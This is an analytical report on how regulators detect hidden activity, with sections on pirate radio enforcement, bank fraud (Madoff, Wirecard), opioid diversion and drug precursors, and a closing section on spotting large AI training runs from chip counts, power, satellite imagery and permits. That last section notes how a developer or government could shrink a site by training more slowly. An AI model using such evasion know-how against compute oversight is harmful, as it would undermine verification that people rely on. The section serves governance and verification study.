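These are the most stubborn cases, since a station that closes after the first letter doesn't make the news. Nobody publishes a regular count of pirates on the air, so we can't tell whether the Act has reduced their number. The fall in landlord warnings could mean fewer pirates or less searching, and the FCC hired nobody under the Act in fiscal 2025. The FCC does say that stations often stop broadcasting for a while and then return.

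### Why the fines don't clear the band

Enforcement is slow, and a station can sell advertising the whole time. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2025) against Radio Touche Douce covers 22 days of broadcasting in February and March 2023, but the FCC didn't propose the fine until January 2024 or make it final until June 2025. In Waterbury, Connecticut, a $40,000 fine took about 18 months to go from proposed to final even though the operator had essentially ignored it, according to Jacobson's *‘Poderosa’ Punch* (2026).

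The FCC also can't collect a final fine itself, and has to ask the Justice Department to sue. In June 2026, eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* that an FCC fine creates no duty to pay. Unpaid fines carry no interest and no penalty. The Justice Department "may—but need not" sue within five years, and if it does, a jury hears the whole case afresh.

The FCC had warned that losing this case would force it to go to court for its fines, slowing enforcement, according to Radio Ink's *FCC Steps Up Pirate Radio Fight as SCOTUS Review Looms*. It won, but only because its fines aren't binding until it goes to court. More recipients may now refuse to pay, and the Justice Department may decline some cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). Washington lawyers had already told Radio World that the department has higher priorities,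 such as drugs and violent crime.

AT&T and Verizon paid their fines, $57 million and $47 million, before challenging them in court. They told the Supreme Court that no carrier wants to "thumb its nose at its principal regulator". A pirate station has no such relationship with the FCC to protect. Donovan likewise argued in 2018 that the FCC's procedures suit companies that have accepted regulation.

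The probability in the deterrence condition is the operator's chance of actually paying a fine. Suppose agents locate nine stations in ten, the FCC takes a third of those to a final fine, and the Justice Department collects one final fine in ten. These shares are invented, since nobody publishes the real ones. The operator then has a 3 per cent chance of paying, so a $40,000 fine costs $1,200 on average. Perfect detection would raise that average to only $1,333, while collecting every final fine would raise it to $12,000.

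Raising the maximum fine to $2 million does little about this, because most pirates can't pay that much. The operator of Radio Touche Douce gave his average income as under $16,000 a year, according to Media Confidential's *Miami Radio* (2025), so his fine amounts to about 150 years' earnings. Scott Flick, a communications lawyer, told Radio World that a Justice Department lawsuit would be painful enough to deter most individuals whether or not they ever paid. He may be right, but the department would first have to start bringing such lawsuits.

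Dombrowski said the FCC was most successful at getting stations off the air when local district attorneys joined in. New York, New Jersey and Florida make pirate broadcasting a crime, so the police can arrest an operator, which works even on people who have no money to pay a fine. Pressure on landlords works in a similar way, because the building stays where it is when an operator moves. Radio Ink's *FCC Pirate Radio Fines Face New Test After SCOTUS Ruling* (2026) reported that in September 2026, three months after the Supreme Court's ruling, the FCC warned three more property owners, in Cleveland, the Bronx and Brooklyn. A month later the FCC confirmed three more fines of $20,000 each, and Jacobson (2026), in *FCC Affirms Fines For Pirate Radio Operations*, asked what it could do if nobody paid.

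Officials in other fields also fail to use information they have. American drug enforcers, for example, had years of distribution records and did not act on them.

### Signals that are hard to find, and receivers

Radio transmitters are this easy to find only when they are meant to reach a large audience. Wireless headsets and car keys also transmit, but they reach only about 30 metres, and the FCC lets people use them without a licence. A station with a range of 5 km covers 79 square kilometres, so agents could check all of Brooklyn, about 180 square kilometres, from a handful of places. With a range of 30 metres, a transmitter covers less than 0.003 square kilometres, so the same search would take more than 60,000 stops. More sensitive equipment would reduce that number, but hardly enough to make the search practical. The exemption poses little risk to the public, because a transmitter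 too weak to find is usually too weak to do much harm. There is no reason to expect that activities too small to detect will be similarly harmless in other fields.

Spread-spectrum signals can travel far and still be hard to notice. The sender uses a code to spread a message over a much wider band than it needs, and a receiver with the same code puts it back together. If the band is 1,000 times wider, the signal's power at any one frequency is 1,000 times lower, and a scanner without the code may pick up only noise. GPS signals, for example, are weaker than the background noise by the time they reach a phone, which can find them because it has the codes. A pirate station can't use this method because its listeners have ordinary FM radios.

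Receivers are hard to detect because their circuits leak too little radiation for anyone to search a city for it. Britain nevertheless requires a licence to watch live television. Its collectors work mainly from a list of addresses that have no licence, rather than with the famous detector vans. Until 2013, the law also required shops to report who had bought a television.

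## How do regulators see something as intangible as a bank's balance sheet?

A balance sheet lists what a bank owns and what it owes. It can't be judged from outside, since a bank with $10 billion in loans may occupy the same kind of office as one with $1 billion. Governments still limit entry tightly. In the United States, taking deposits from the public without authorisation can bring five years in prison. Supervisors rely almost entirely on accounting records, and they benefit from the fact that a bank's customers and trading partners record the same transactions for their own purposes.

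### Charters, call reports and examiners

An American bank needs a charter, or licence. The founders submit a business plan, proof of capital and details of their own finances and careers, and the regulator can turn them down. Once open, the bank files a "call report" every quarter, usually within 30 days of the quarter's end. The report breaks down the bank's loans, deposits, capital, income and overdue debts, and the public can read most of it.

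The name "call report" dates from the nineteenth century, when officials called for the figures on unannounced dates. Banks now know the dates in advance and can prepare. *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* (2009), which the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote with four colleagues, says that banks "window-dress" their accounts at year-end to look as if they hold more ready money than usual. It suggests making banks report an average of weekly or monthly figures instead.

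Examiners also visit every bank at least once a year, or every 18 months if it is small and sound. They read a sample of loan files, check that the collateral exists and test the bank's internal controls. Larger banks must hire an outside auditor. An employee who knowingly makes a false entry in a bank's books faces up to 30 years in prison.

All of this applies to licensed banks. Unlicensed competitors are rarer than pirate radio stations, partly because a bank licence is worth so much. A licensed bank can raise money cheaply because the government insures its deposits, and it can borrow from the central bank in a panic and settle payments directly with other banks. An unlicensed bank can do none of this, and it needs an account at a licensed bank to move money electronically. The licensed bank has to identify its customers and report suspicious payments. These obstacles reduce what an operator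 gains by staying outside the law. Pirate radio stations don't face them, because any FM radio can pick up their broadcasts.

### A false figure and the ledger that contradicts it

Companies use double-entry bookkeeping, which records each transaction in two places so that assets always equal debts plus the owners' equity. Suppose Alpha, a payments company, has $20 million in cash at Harbour Bank and customers owe it another $30 million. It owes $40 million, so the owners' equity is $10 million.

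Alpha records a fake $15 million sale to look more profitable. The amount customers owe and Alpha's equity both rise by $15 million, so the books still balance and checking the arithmetic won't reveal the lie. But the customer doesn't exist, and an unpaid bill attracts questions. Alpha then records the bill as paid, which turns the $15 million into cash on its books.

| $ million | True position | Alpha's books | Harbour Bank's ledger |
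|---|---|---|---|
| Cash at Harbour Bank | 20 | 35 | Owes Alpha 20 |
| Owed by customers | 30 | 30 | – |
| Debts | 40 | 40 | – |
| Owners' equity | 10 | 25 | – |

Alpha's cash at Harbour is money that Harbour owes Alpha, so it appears in both banks' records. If Alpha reports $35 million and Harbour's ledger shows $20 million, an auditor can find the gap just by writing to Harbour. If somebody at Harbour agreed to change the ledger to $35 million, Harbour would owe $15 million more without having received anything in return. It would have to report a loss or invent an asset of its own, such as a larger balance at the central bank, which keeps its own ledger. Each invented asset would need another accomplice to confirm it, and the fraud would be exposed when somebody refused.

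The check works only if the auditor gets the answer directly from Harbour, not from Alpha. It also requires a second record. To check an AI developer's report of its training compute, for example, an auditor would need a matching record at a chip supplier or data centre.

### Why Madoff lasted

An unlicensed bank has to find depositors, and any of them may mention the offer to a journalist or a regulator. In 1992 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment firms, heard of an unregistered company offering "special" customers "100%" safe investments with high and very steady returns. It suspected a Ponzi scheme, in which the operator pays existing clients with new clients' money, and made sure the customers got their money back. It also learned that the company had placed all the money with Bernard Madoff, a prominent New York stockbroker, but did not investigate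 him.

The SEC found the unregistered company but missed the fraud behind it, which was run by a registered broker, Bernard Madoff. The fraud continued until he confessed in December 2008, at least 16 years later. ABA Journal puts the scheme at $65 billion, the total on clients' statements, but the money clients had paid in and lost was less than a third of that.

The difference between the two totals helps to explain why the scheme lasted. If clients reinvest a reported 10 per cent annual return for 15 years, each dollar they deposited becomes $4.18 on their statements, while the operator still holds at most the original dollar. Clients who believe they have quadrupled their money don't complain, and the operator is in trouble only when many of them try to withdraw it at once. In late 2008 Madoff's clients asked to withdraw about $7 billion.

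Other people did complain. The SEC's inspector general investigated how the agency handled their warnings and reported his findings to the Senate in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009). The SEC received six substantive complaints between June 1992 and December 2008. One, submitted in several versions between 2000 and 2005, described about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". The SEC conducted three examinations and two investigations related to Madoff's investment business but never verified his trades with an independent third party.

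It came close several times:

- In 1992 examiners wanted records from the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which keeps central records of who holds American shares. They got them from Madoff instead of from DTC.
- In one of two examinations in 2004 and 2005, staff drafted a letter asking an industry body for trading data but never sent it, because they thought the reply would take too long to review.
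- In the other, a firm that Madoff claimed to use for clearing trades replied that his account had shown no activity in the period. The official who received the answer did not follow it up.
- In the last investigation, staff learned that Madoff had held no options on a date they had asked about, and took it no further.

In 2006 Madoff gave investigators his account number at the Depository Trust Company and expected them to call the company the following Monday. He later said, "I thought it was the end, game over," but the investigators didn't call.

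If each of the five inquiries had an independent 50 per cent chance of making that check, there would have been a 97 per cent chance that at least one made it. But the inquiries shared the same weaknesses. Inexperienced staff looked for other offences and accepted Madoff's explanations. The two examinations in 2004 and 2005 overlapped, and one team learned about the other from Madoff. The last investigation mostly concerned whether he should register as an investment adviser. He registered in 2006, but the SEC's adviser unit never examined him afterwards.

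The failed inquiries also did harm, because Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him. Several private firms, with no power to demand documents, had looked at the same warning signs and decided not to invest. Regulators had another chance to detect the fraud through the payment system, because Madoff's clients' money went through JPMorgan Chase. The bank reported its suspicions to the British authorities in October 2008 but not to the American ones, and in 2014 it paid $1.7 billion to settle criminal charges over this failure.

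### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

EY, the auditor of the German payments company Wirecard, had confirmations of the company's cash, but they were false. In June 2020 EY announced that €1.9 billion was missing, about a quarter of the balance sheet according to Jakubeit (2021), *The Wirecard scandal and the role of Bafin*. The money was supposed to be in escrow accounts at two banks in the Philippines, but both denied that Wirecard was a customer, and the account numbers didn't match any accounts. Wirecard, which had joined Germany's index of 30 leading companies in 2018, filed for insolvency on 25 June.

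Auditors can't check everything, so they commonly choose items with a probability proportional to their value. Ten such choices would include a false item worth a quarter of the balance sheet 94 per cent of the time. Choosing the item doesn't help if the auditor then accepts a forged reply, and EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for years.

The supervisors had less excuse for relying on documents, because journalists had been publishing allegations about the company since 2015. Germany then had a two-stage system in which a private panel, FREP, examined companies' accounts and the state regulator, BaFin, could step in if necessary. *Fast Track Peer Review* (2020), by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), describes several failures in their work. FREP did not select Wirecard's accounts for 2015, 2016 or 2017 for examination, despite the press reports. In early 2019 newspapers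 questioned whether a large part of Wirecard's business existed, but the two bodies did not widen their inquiry to cover it until October.

They also had different ideas about who should deal with suspected fraud, and secrecy rules kept them from sharing some of what they knew. Both had a duty to report suspected crimes to prosecutors, but ESMA doubted they had the powers to gather enough evidence to do so. BaFin rejected the criticism that it should have asked for another examination, according to Daily Sabah.

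In 2019 BaFin had temporarily banned new bets against Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against *Financial Times* journalists who had reported the allegations. It supervised Wirecard's banking subsidiary but treated the parent as a technology company, so most of the group was outside banking supervision.

Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, says he was a victim of the fraud. His judges called this theory baseless in September 2026 (Rhein-Zeitung, *Wirecard-Prozess*, 2026). The verdict is due on 14 January 2027 (Heute, *Vor Wirecard-Urteil*, 2026), more than six years after the money turned out to be missing.

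### Banking outside the boundary

Banks can also keep business off their balance sheets legally, by moving it to companies that banking rules don't cover. Before 2008 many set up "conduits" and structured investment vehicles (SIVs), which borrowed for weeks or months at a time and bought mortgage securities and other long-term debt. A bank does much the same when it uses deposits to make mortgage loans, but these vehicles borrowed from professional investors instead of taking deposits, so they needed no bank charter. The bank behind a conduit usually promised to lend to it if investors stopped doing so.

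The rules made this very attractive. A bank needed $8 of its own capital for an ordinary $100 business loan, but from 2004 American rules required only 80 cents for a short-term promise to lend $100 to a conduit. With $8 of capital, a bank could support $100 of loans on its own books or $1,000 in a conduit.

Short-term debt of the kind that financed conduits reached about $1.3 trillion worldwide in July 2007. Investors then grew worried about American mortgages and stopped renewing the debt, and by December the total had fallen by more than a third. Banks had to take the assets back or lend against them. In December, Citigroup took $49 billion of assets from its structured investment vehicles (SIVs) onto its balance sheet.

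Supervisors didn't need to search for these vehicles. American call reports even had lines for the credit banks had promised to conduits. Yet *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* notes that many supervisors seemed to be taken by surprise in 2007. The entry limit applied to taking deposits, which these vehicles didn't do, so better detection of unlicensed deposit-taking would have made no difference.

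Goodhart (2008), in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation*, argued that almost any effective financial rule pushes business outside the regulated sector. Such a rule usually reduces the profits of the firms it covers. Competitors outside the rule then earn more and attract business, and the regulated firms open subsidiaries or associated companies there to get a share of it. This moves risk to where supervisors know least about it. In a crisis, the flow reverses. Investors move their money from the unregulated firms to where the state protects it, so the unregulated firms have to sell assets quickly, which pushes prices down further and makes the crisis worse.

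Regulating every firm, or none, would abolish the boundary between regulated and unregulated firms. Goodhart and his colleagues think that voters wouldn't accept the consequences of leaving banks unregulated, and that controlling all finance is incompatible with a market economy. Governments could instead forbid banks from owning or lending to unregulated firms. But foreign banks could take over the lending, or hedge funds could set up their own bank-like institution.

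The paper's own proposal is to regulate only firms whose failure would disrupt an important market, and to let the others choose between staying small and accepting supervision. It concedes that firms cluster just below any size limit, but treats this as a minor problem because a small firm can fail without a rescue. It would also put the boundary where few customers are likely to cross it. For example, hedge funds could stay largely unregulated if they accepted only large investments, so that ordinary savers couldn't switch between them and bank accounts in a panic. Rules that apply mainly during booms would also give firms less reason to leave the regulated sector.

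Another reply is that business leaving the regulated sector isn't always a problem. Foreign banks financed Canary Wharf, a huge office development in London, and British supervisors were relieved that their own banks hadn't. But this reply holds only if the government can let the outside lenders fail. In the early 1970s, British "fringe banks", which operated outside the main controls, did much of the country's property lending. When the property market collapsed in 1973, the Bank of England organised a rescue, known as the Lifeboat, for the sounder fringe banks. The Banking Act of 1979 extended regulation to all banks.

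National borders make the problem harder. Goodhart and Lastra's *Border Problems* (2010) treats them as a second boundary, because law and supervision differ between states.

The boundary argument doesn't predict how much business will move. A bank licence brings insured deposits and access to payments, so a bank may put up with costly rules to keep it. Goodhart and his colleagues themselves say the boundary problem doesn't make regulation a waste of time. They recommend that supervisors study how firms are trying to get around a new rule, and they suspect that a rule nobody tries to avoid may have no effect.

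### How much finance is now outside the banks?

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, tries to deal with the boundary by looking at what firms do rather than which licence they hold. Its "narrow measure" covers non-banks whose lending or investing could expose them to bank-like risks, for example because they borrow short-term or let investors withdraw quickly. The FSB's *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025* (2025) gives the latest figures, which are for the end of 2024.

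| | Assets | Share of global financial assets | Growth in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All non-banks, including insurers and pension funds | $256.8 trillion | 51.0% | 9.4% |
| Non-banks in the narrow measure | $76.3 trillion | 15.4% | 12.7% |
| Banks | $191.3 trillion | 38.0% | 4.7% |

The narrow measure is part of the non-bank total, though the FSB calculates it for a slightly smaller group of countries. These totals don't measure lawbreaking or even a lack of regulation, since insurers and pension funds have their own supervisors. The narrow measure also doesn't account for existing safeguards, so it may overstate the danger.

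Private credit, meaning loans that non-banks negotiate directly with companies, is much harder to measure. Regulators in the participating countries could identify about $0.5 trillion of it, a quarter to a third of the $1.5 trillion to $2.0 trillion in commercial estimates. The gap is partly because some countries sent no figures, but regulators also have no common definition of private credit and often can't tell whether a fund made a loan itself or bought it from a bank. The narrow measure excludes most private credit funds because they rarely depend on short-term borrowing.

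American regulators have said they want to bring more non-banks into the bank regulatory system, according to American Banker's *Global nonbank sector surged in 2024*. For now, much of what they know about these lenders comes from the banks that finance them. Since the end of 2024, larger banks have had to break down their loans to non-bank lenders by type of borrower in their call reports.

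## What do drug regulators see, and what do they miss?

Drug regulators, like bank supervisors, work mainly from records. These records give quantities in tablets and grams, so an auditor can compare them with the stock on the shelf. Very little moves through the licensed trade without a record, but nobody files reports on the unlicensed trade, so regulators have to infer its activity from crops, seizures, prices and deaths.

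### The closed system

The American rules date from the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, which sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I is for drugs with no accepted medical use, such as heroin. Schedule II is for medicines with a high risk of abuse, such as the painkillers oxycodone and fentanyl, and the rules loosen from there to Schedule V. Everybody who handles these drugs lawfully, from importer to pharmacist, must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Officials call this chain of registrants a closed system and describe a drug that leaves it as "diverted".

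The DEA had 1.73 million registrants in 2018, but only about 1,500 were manufacturers and distributors (DEA 2018). It inspects manufacturers and distributors before registering them. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration’s Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019) found that the DEA rarely does this for doctors and pharmacists, and that it largely trusts applicants to disclose past offences. Somebody who loses a registration can apply for a new one the next day.

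The next control is on quantity. Each year the DEA sets a ceiling on national output of every Schedule I and II drug, after the Food and Drug Administration estimates how much the country needs. The DEA divides the ceiling among the companies that make the raw drug. It also sets quotas on how much of the drug other companies can buy to turn into tablets.

Manufacturers and distributors report their stocks and transactions to ARCOS, a DEA database that follows each drug from the factory to the pharmacy, hospital or doctor (DEA, *Automation of Reports and Consolidated Orders System (ARCOS)*). It covers all of Schedules I and II but only parts of III and IV. It does not track drugs to the patient (DEA 2019). The states keep separate databases of prescriptions, and some limit what federal agents can see.

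The DEA office that sets the quotas also prepares the American figures for an international system. Under the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961, governments tell the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), a panel of experts in Vienna, how much of each narcotic their country will need in the coming year. If a government sends nothing, the Board makes the estimate itself. The estimated total limits what the country may manufacture and import. Governments also report their imports and exports, so every lawful shipment should appear in two countries' reports, and the Board can ask about any difference.

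INCB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes this monitoring as effective at preventing diversion. The Board is judging its own work, but its view is supported by the fact that most illegal heroin and fentanyl comes from illegal laboratories rather than lawful shipments. The estimates are a poor guide to medical need because they record what a government expects its country to use. West and Central Africa had 25 standard daily doses of pharmaceutical opioids per million people, while rich countries had nearly 18,000.

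### Finding 40,000 missing tablets

Suppose a distributor files these figures for one quarter.

| | Tablets |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 500,000 |
| Received from manufacturers | + 2,000,000 |
| Shipped to pharmacies | − 1,900,000 |
| Stock there should be | 600,000 |
| Stock inspectors count | 560,000 |
| Missing | 40,000 |

The distributor has lost 40,000 tablets or somebody has stolen them. If it hides the gap by reporting that it received only 1,960,000, that figure won't match the manufacturer's report of 2,000,000. If it instead claims to have shipped 1,940,000, there is no second report to compare, because pharmacies don't report to ARCOS. To check the claim, an inspector has to visit the pharmacies and read their records.

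A pharmacy's records can also balance while large numbers of tablets are diverted to illegal use. Suppose a doctor sells prescriptions to anyone who pays, and a pharmacy fills them. The pharmacy receives 200,000 tablets a month and dispenses all of them against signed prescriptions, so the only sign of trouble is the size of its orders.

Even the size of a pharmacy's total purchases may be hard for its suppliers to notice. If five distributors each send 40,000 tablets and the average pharmacy in the area takes 50,000, each distributor sees a customer slightly below average. ARCOS records all five shipments, which total four times the average. Until February 2018, distributors could not see in ARCOS how many competitors were supplying the same customer.

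### Billions of pills on record

Most of the diversion behind the American opioid crisis was of the second kind. The DEA raised the ceiling for oxycodone from 34,482 kg in 2002 to 153,750 kg in 2013, enough for about 15 billion 10-milligram tablets. The ceiling is supposed to follow medical need, but officials judge need partly from past sales, which include sales to corrupt clinics. The DEA did not explicitly add diversion to the factors it considers when setting quotas until 2018.

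ARCOS recorded where opioid pills were shipped. Its data for 2006 to 2012, which became public in 2019 through lawsuits against drug companies in a federal court in Ohio, show about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills, or around 36 a year for every American. A committee of the House of Representatives found in 2018 that distributors had sent 20.8 million opioid pills over about a decade to two pharmacies in Williamson, West Virginia, a town of some 3,000 people.

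Some companies reported monthly and others quarterly, so the DEA often waited a full year for complete data. A problem that emerged in 2018 would appear in its lists of targets some time in 2019. ARCOS also left out nine opioid compounds in the lower schedules, including tramadol. But a year's delay can't explain why the failure lasted more than a decade.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found weaknesses at almost every later step. Companies must tell the DEA about suspicious orders, and the agency built a database for these reports in 2008. The database held reports from 8 of about 1,400 companies, because the others sent theirs to local offices. When the Inspector General's office asked for the local reports, the DEA couldn't find them. Headquarters gave the local offices a fixed list of inspections and judged them on whether they completed it. One office still ran its own campaign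 against pharmacies dispensing unusual volumes, and got 134 registrants to give up their registrations between 2013 and 2016.

The DEA's strongest enforcement tool is an order that suspends a registration immediately. It issued 59 of these in fiscal 2011 and 5 in fiscal 2015. A large operation in Florida had pushed up the earlier figure, and a federal judge had criticised the agency for presenting weak evidence. Relations between DEA investigators and lawyers were also bad. In 2015 the lawyers did not approve a suspension for a California doctor who investigators said was supplying opioids to three addicted patients in exchange for sex. The lawyers said the file contained none of the prescriptions. Prosecutors took the case and the doctor pleaded guilty.

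The lawyers had a point, since hospices and cancer clinics also order large amounts, and an unusual volume proves nothing by itself. But a regulator that knows the address and can demand the prescriptions can settle the question in days. The slower procedure let registrants keep operating during the case, and the head of the agency took ten months on average to decide after a judge's recommendation.

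### Estimating crops and laboratories

No maker of illegal drugs reports its output, so the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimates it. For plant-based drugs, it multiplies the area under cultivation, measured from satellite images and field surveys, by the yield per hectare. According to BOL News' *Afghanistan tops global opium production, UN finds*, Afghan farmers grew opium poppies on 10,200 hectares in 2025 and produced 296 tonnes of opium, or about 29 kg per hectare. If the true yield were 20 per cent higher, output would be 355 tonnes.

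That is accurate enough to show big changes. The Taliban banned the crop in 2022, and Afghan output has since fallen by 95 per cent, from 6,200 tonnes. World output in 2025 was 2,100 tonnes, more than 70 per cent below 2022, according to UNODC's *List of findings*.

Cocaine estimates work the same way, though seeing the crop has done little to stop production. Estimated output reached a record 4,100 tonnes in 2024, over four times the level of a decade earlier. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that authorities seized 2,275 tonnes in 2023, when estimated output was 3,708 tonnes. Seized cocaine often contains other substances, so authorities caught a smaller share than those figures imply. The share was still large, but the market kept growing.

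Synthetic drugs have no crop for UNODC to measure. Chemists can make them anywhere, including close to customers, so the drugs cross fewer borders. Analysts rely instead on seizures, laboratory raids, prices and deaths. Seizures rise when there are more drugs, but also when police search harder. The FCC's warning letters are a poor count of pirate stations for the same reason. Plant-based drugs still dominate the world market, so measuring crops remains useful for now.

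### Controlling the ingredients

Synthetic drugs don't need fields that governments can watch, so governments have tried to monitor the chemicals used to make them, known as precursors. A 1988 UN convention lists the most important ones. Exporting countries can notify the importing country before a shipment leaves, and the importing country can object if it doesn't recognise the buyer.

This sometimes works very well. In March 2025, such a notification stopped three tonnes of a chemical used to make fentanyl (Mishra, 2026). The INCB calculated that this was enough to make between 1.4 and 3.3 tonnes of the drug.

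When governments restrict a drug's ingredients, producers tend to move or change their methods, as happened with methamphetamine. In 2005 and 2006 the United States restricted sales of cold medicines containing the drug's main ingredient, and police soon found far fewer home laboratories. Large Mexican producers supplied the market instead, and when Mexico banned the ingredient too, they switched to different chemicals. Methamphetamine sold in the United States later became cheaper and purer than it had been before the restrictions.

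Chemists now design precursors to fall outside the lists of controlled substances. Most precursors in use today are not controlled in any country, according to *Half a Million Dead, One in Twelve Treated* (Anderson, 2026), an account of UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026*. The lists of finished drugs have the same problem. International controls have added 92 new psychoactive substances since 2014, while laboratories identified 118 previously unreported ones in 2024 alone.

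An ingredient is a chokepoint only if it has few suppliers and no good substitutes. Fentanyl's ingredients come from the ordinary chemical industry, mainly in China and India according to American intelligence, and chemists can replace one with another. UNODC concludes that expertise and precursor supplies are the only real barriers to making synthetic drugs, and that they are "too easily overcome".

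### Potency and the size of the search

The INCB's figures for the intercepted shipment, 1.4 to 3.3 tonnes of fentanyl and 700 million to 1.6 billion doses, imply about 2 milligrams per dose, or about 500,000 doses per kilogram. UNODC puts fentanyl at roughly 50 times the strength of heroin, so an equivalent dose of heroin is about 100 milligrams, and a kilogram contains about 10,000 doses.

Suppose smugglers send 100 million doses in one-kilogram parcels, hidden among 100 million innocent parcels. A scanner that flags every drug parcel and one innocent parcel in a thousand would raise 100,000 false alarms.

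| Drug | Doses per kilogram | Drug parcels | False alarms per drug parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heroin | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Fentanyl | 500,000 | 200 | 500 |
| An opioid five times as strong as fentanyl | 2.5 million | 40 | 2,500 |

The scanner is equally good in all three rows, but inspectors open 50 times as many innocent parcels for each parcel of fentanyl they find as for each parcel of heroin. The last row is plausible because some nitazenes, a newer family of synthetic opioids, are stronger than fentanyl, and they have turned up in 37 countries since 2019.

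A more potent drug also needs a smaller production site. Making those 10 tonnes of heroin takes at least 100 tonnes of opium, which at the Afghan yield requires about 3,400 hectares of poppies, a third of the area the country planted in 2025. The equivalent 200 kg of fentanyl needs no farmland. Centrifuges similarly made uranium enrichment harder to detect, and falling compute needs could make AI training harder to detect too.

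Officials who measure seizures by weight can also misjudge which drugs matter. Codeine and tramadol are the pharmaceutical opioids seized in the largest quantities worldwide, but UNODC's *Seizures of pharmaceutical drugs* ranks fentanyl and carfentanil, a much stronger relative of fentanyl, first after adjusting for purity and counting daily doses.

### Lawful makers and all makers

Licensed companies make fentanyl for hospitals under a DEA quota, and the agency knows who these companies are and how much they may produce. Most fentanyl deaths are caused by fentanyl from laboratories that never applied for a licence, so the quota doesn't affect them. The DEA's diversion squads may not work on cases that involve only fentanyl made abroad and smuggled in, because their funding is reserved for diversion from the lawful supply.

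Limiting the number of lawful makers has worked. The DEA decides who may make a Schedule II drug, and it cut the production limit for oxycodone by 38 per cent between 2013 and 2018 to reduce supply. It failed in the opioid crisis because it set the limit too high and poorly supervised those operating under it.

The lower ceiling did not limit the total number of makers. American opioid deaths rose from about 3 per 100,000 people in 2000 to 15 in 2017, by which time heroin and illicit fentanyl had overtaken prescription pills as the main cause. A presidential commission noted the hypothesis that some users had turned to the illegal market because prescription opioids had become scarcer and more expensive. If so, this is the boundary problem that Goodhart described in finance, with deadlier results.

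Nobody knows how many people would make drugs without the bans, so UNODC's figures don't prove that punishment doesn't work, although *Documenting failure, avoiding solutions* (2026) claims they do. The paper comes from IDPC, a network that campaigns for drug policy reform. Illegal heroin costs far more than hospitals pay for comparable medicines, which suggests that the bans do hold back supply. Governments can also shut down production when it is conspicuous and they control the territory. The Taliban did this with poppies, and since the fall of Assad the new Syrian authorities have dismantled 16 mostly industrial-scale laboratories that made captagon, an amphetamine pill.

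But each success raises the price, and so the profit for makers who remain or replace the old ones. Heroin prices in 12 major markets have doubled in two years, to nearly $500 per pure gram. UNODC's research chief expects a major shortage of Afghan opiates in 2027 and is mainly concerned that synthetic opioids will replace them (United Nations, 2026).

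## How visible is a large AI training run from outside?

Training a frontier AI model is much harder to hide than making fentanyl, because it takes thousands of chips and several megawatts of power, usually in one place. A developer willing to wait longer can use a smaller site.

### How big does the site have to be?

If a run takes *C* operations in total and lasts *t* seconds, and each chip does *r* useful operations per second, the developer needs

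N = C / (r × t)

chips. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another, so a reasonable working figure is 40 per cent of that, or 4 × 10^14. In 90 days, which is 7.8 million seconds, one chip then does about 3.1 × 10^21 operations. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 32,000 chips, and a run of 10^25 needs about 3,200.

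Each H100 draws 700 watts, but the servers, network and cooling need power too. Koopmanschap and Barten allow about 1 kilowatt per chip for the whole site. *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, puts a site's total at roughly twice the chips' draw, or 1.4 kilowatts per chip. The larger run therefore needs 32 to 45 megawatts, more than the heat output of Syria's secret reactor. The table uses the lower figure.

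| Length of run | Chips for 10^26 FLOP | Power | Chips for 10^25 FLOP | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 96,000 | 96 MW | 9,600 | 9.6 MW |
| 90 days | 32,000 | 32 MW | 3,200 | 3.2 MW |
| 180 days | 16,000 | 16 MW | 1,600 | 1.6 MW |
| 1 year | 7,900 | 7.9 MW | 790 | 0.8 MW |

A developer who spreads a three-month training run over a year needs a site only a quarter as large. Commercial developers rarely train that slowly because rivals would overtake them, but a government breaking a treaty might.

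The figures in the table also depend on the precision of the arithmetic. Most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, and an H100 processes those twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. If developers still get 40 per cent of the chip's peak speed, every figure halves.

### What gives a site away

Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory on a satellite image, according to Epoch AI. The chips produce so much heat that the cooling equipment usually extends outside the building, in rows of boxes with fans on top. Backup diesel generators stand in a line along the walls. A substation is nearby, because even a site with its own power plant almost always connects to the grid eventually. A building of similar size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

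Power lines also make the largest sites conspicuous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that even public satellite images show the transmission lines serving aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which need about as much power as hundreds of thousands of chips.

Analysts can estimate a site's capacity by counting its cooling-tower fans. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, and used its model to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which implies 212 megawatts at three gallons per minute per "ton" of cooling (4,396 watts).

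Other estimates are less exact. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its model once produced a far too high estimate of 1.5 gigawatts for a single Microsoft building in Wisconsin because the analysts had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another. Some of Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside, though Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips run hotter.

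Permits often contain more detail than images. In the United States, diesel generators need an air quality permit, so the operator has to tell local officials how many it will install and how powerful they are. Applications may also include the address, the owner's name and blueprints. But not every local government puts its permits online, and the rules differ even more between countries.

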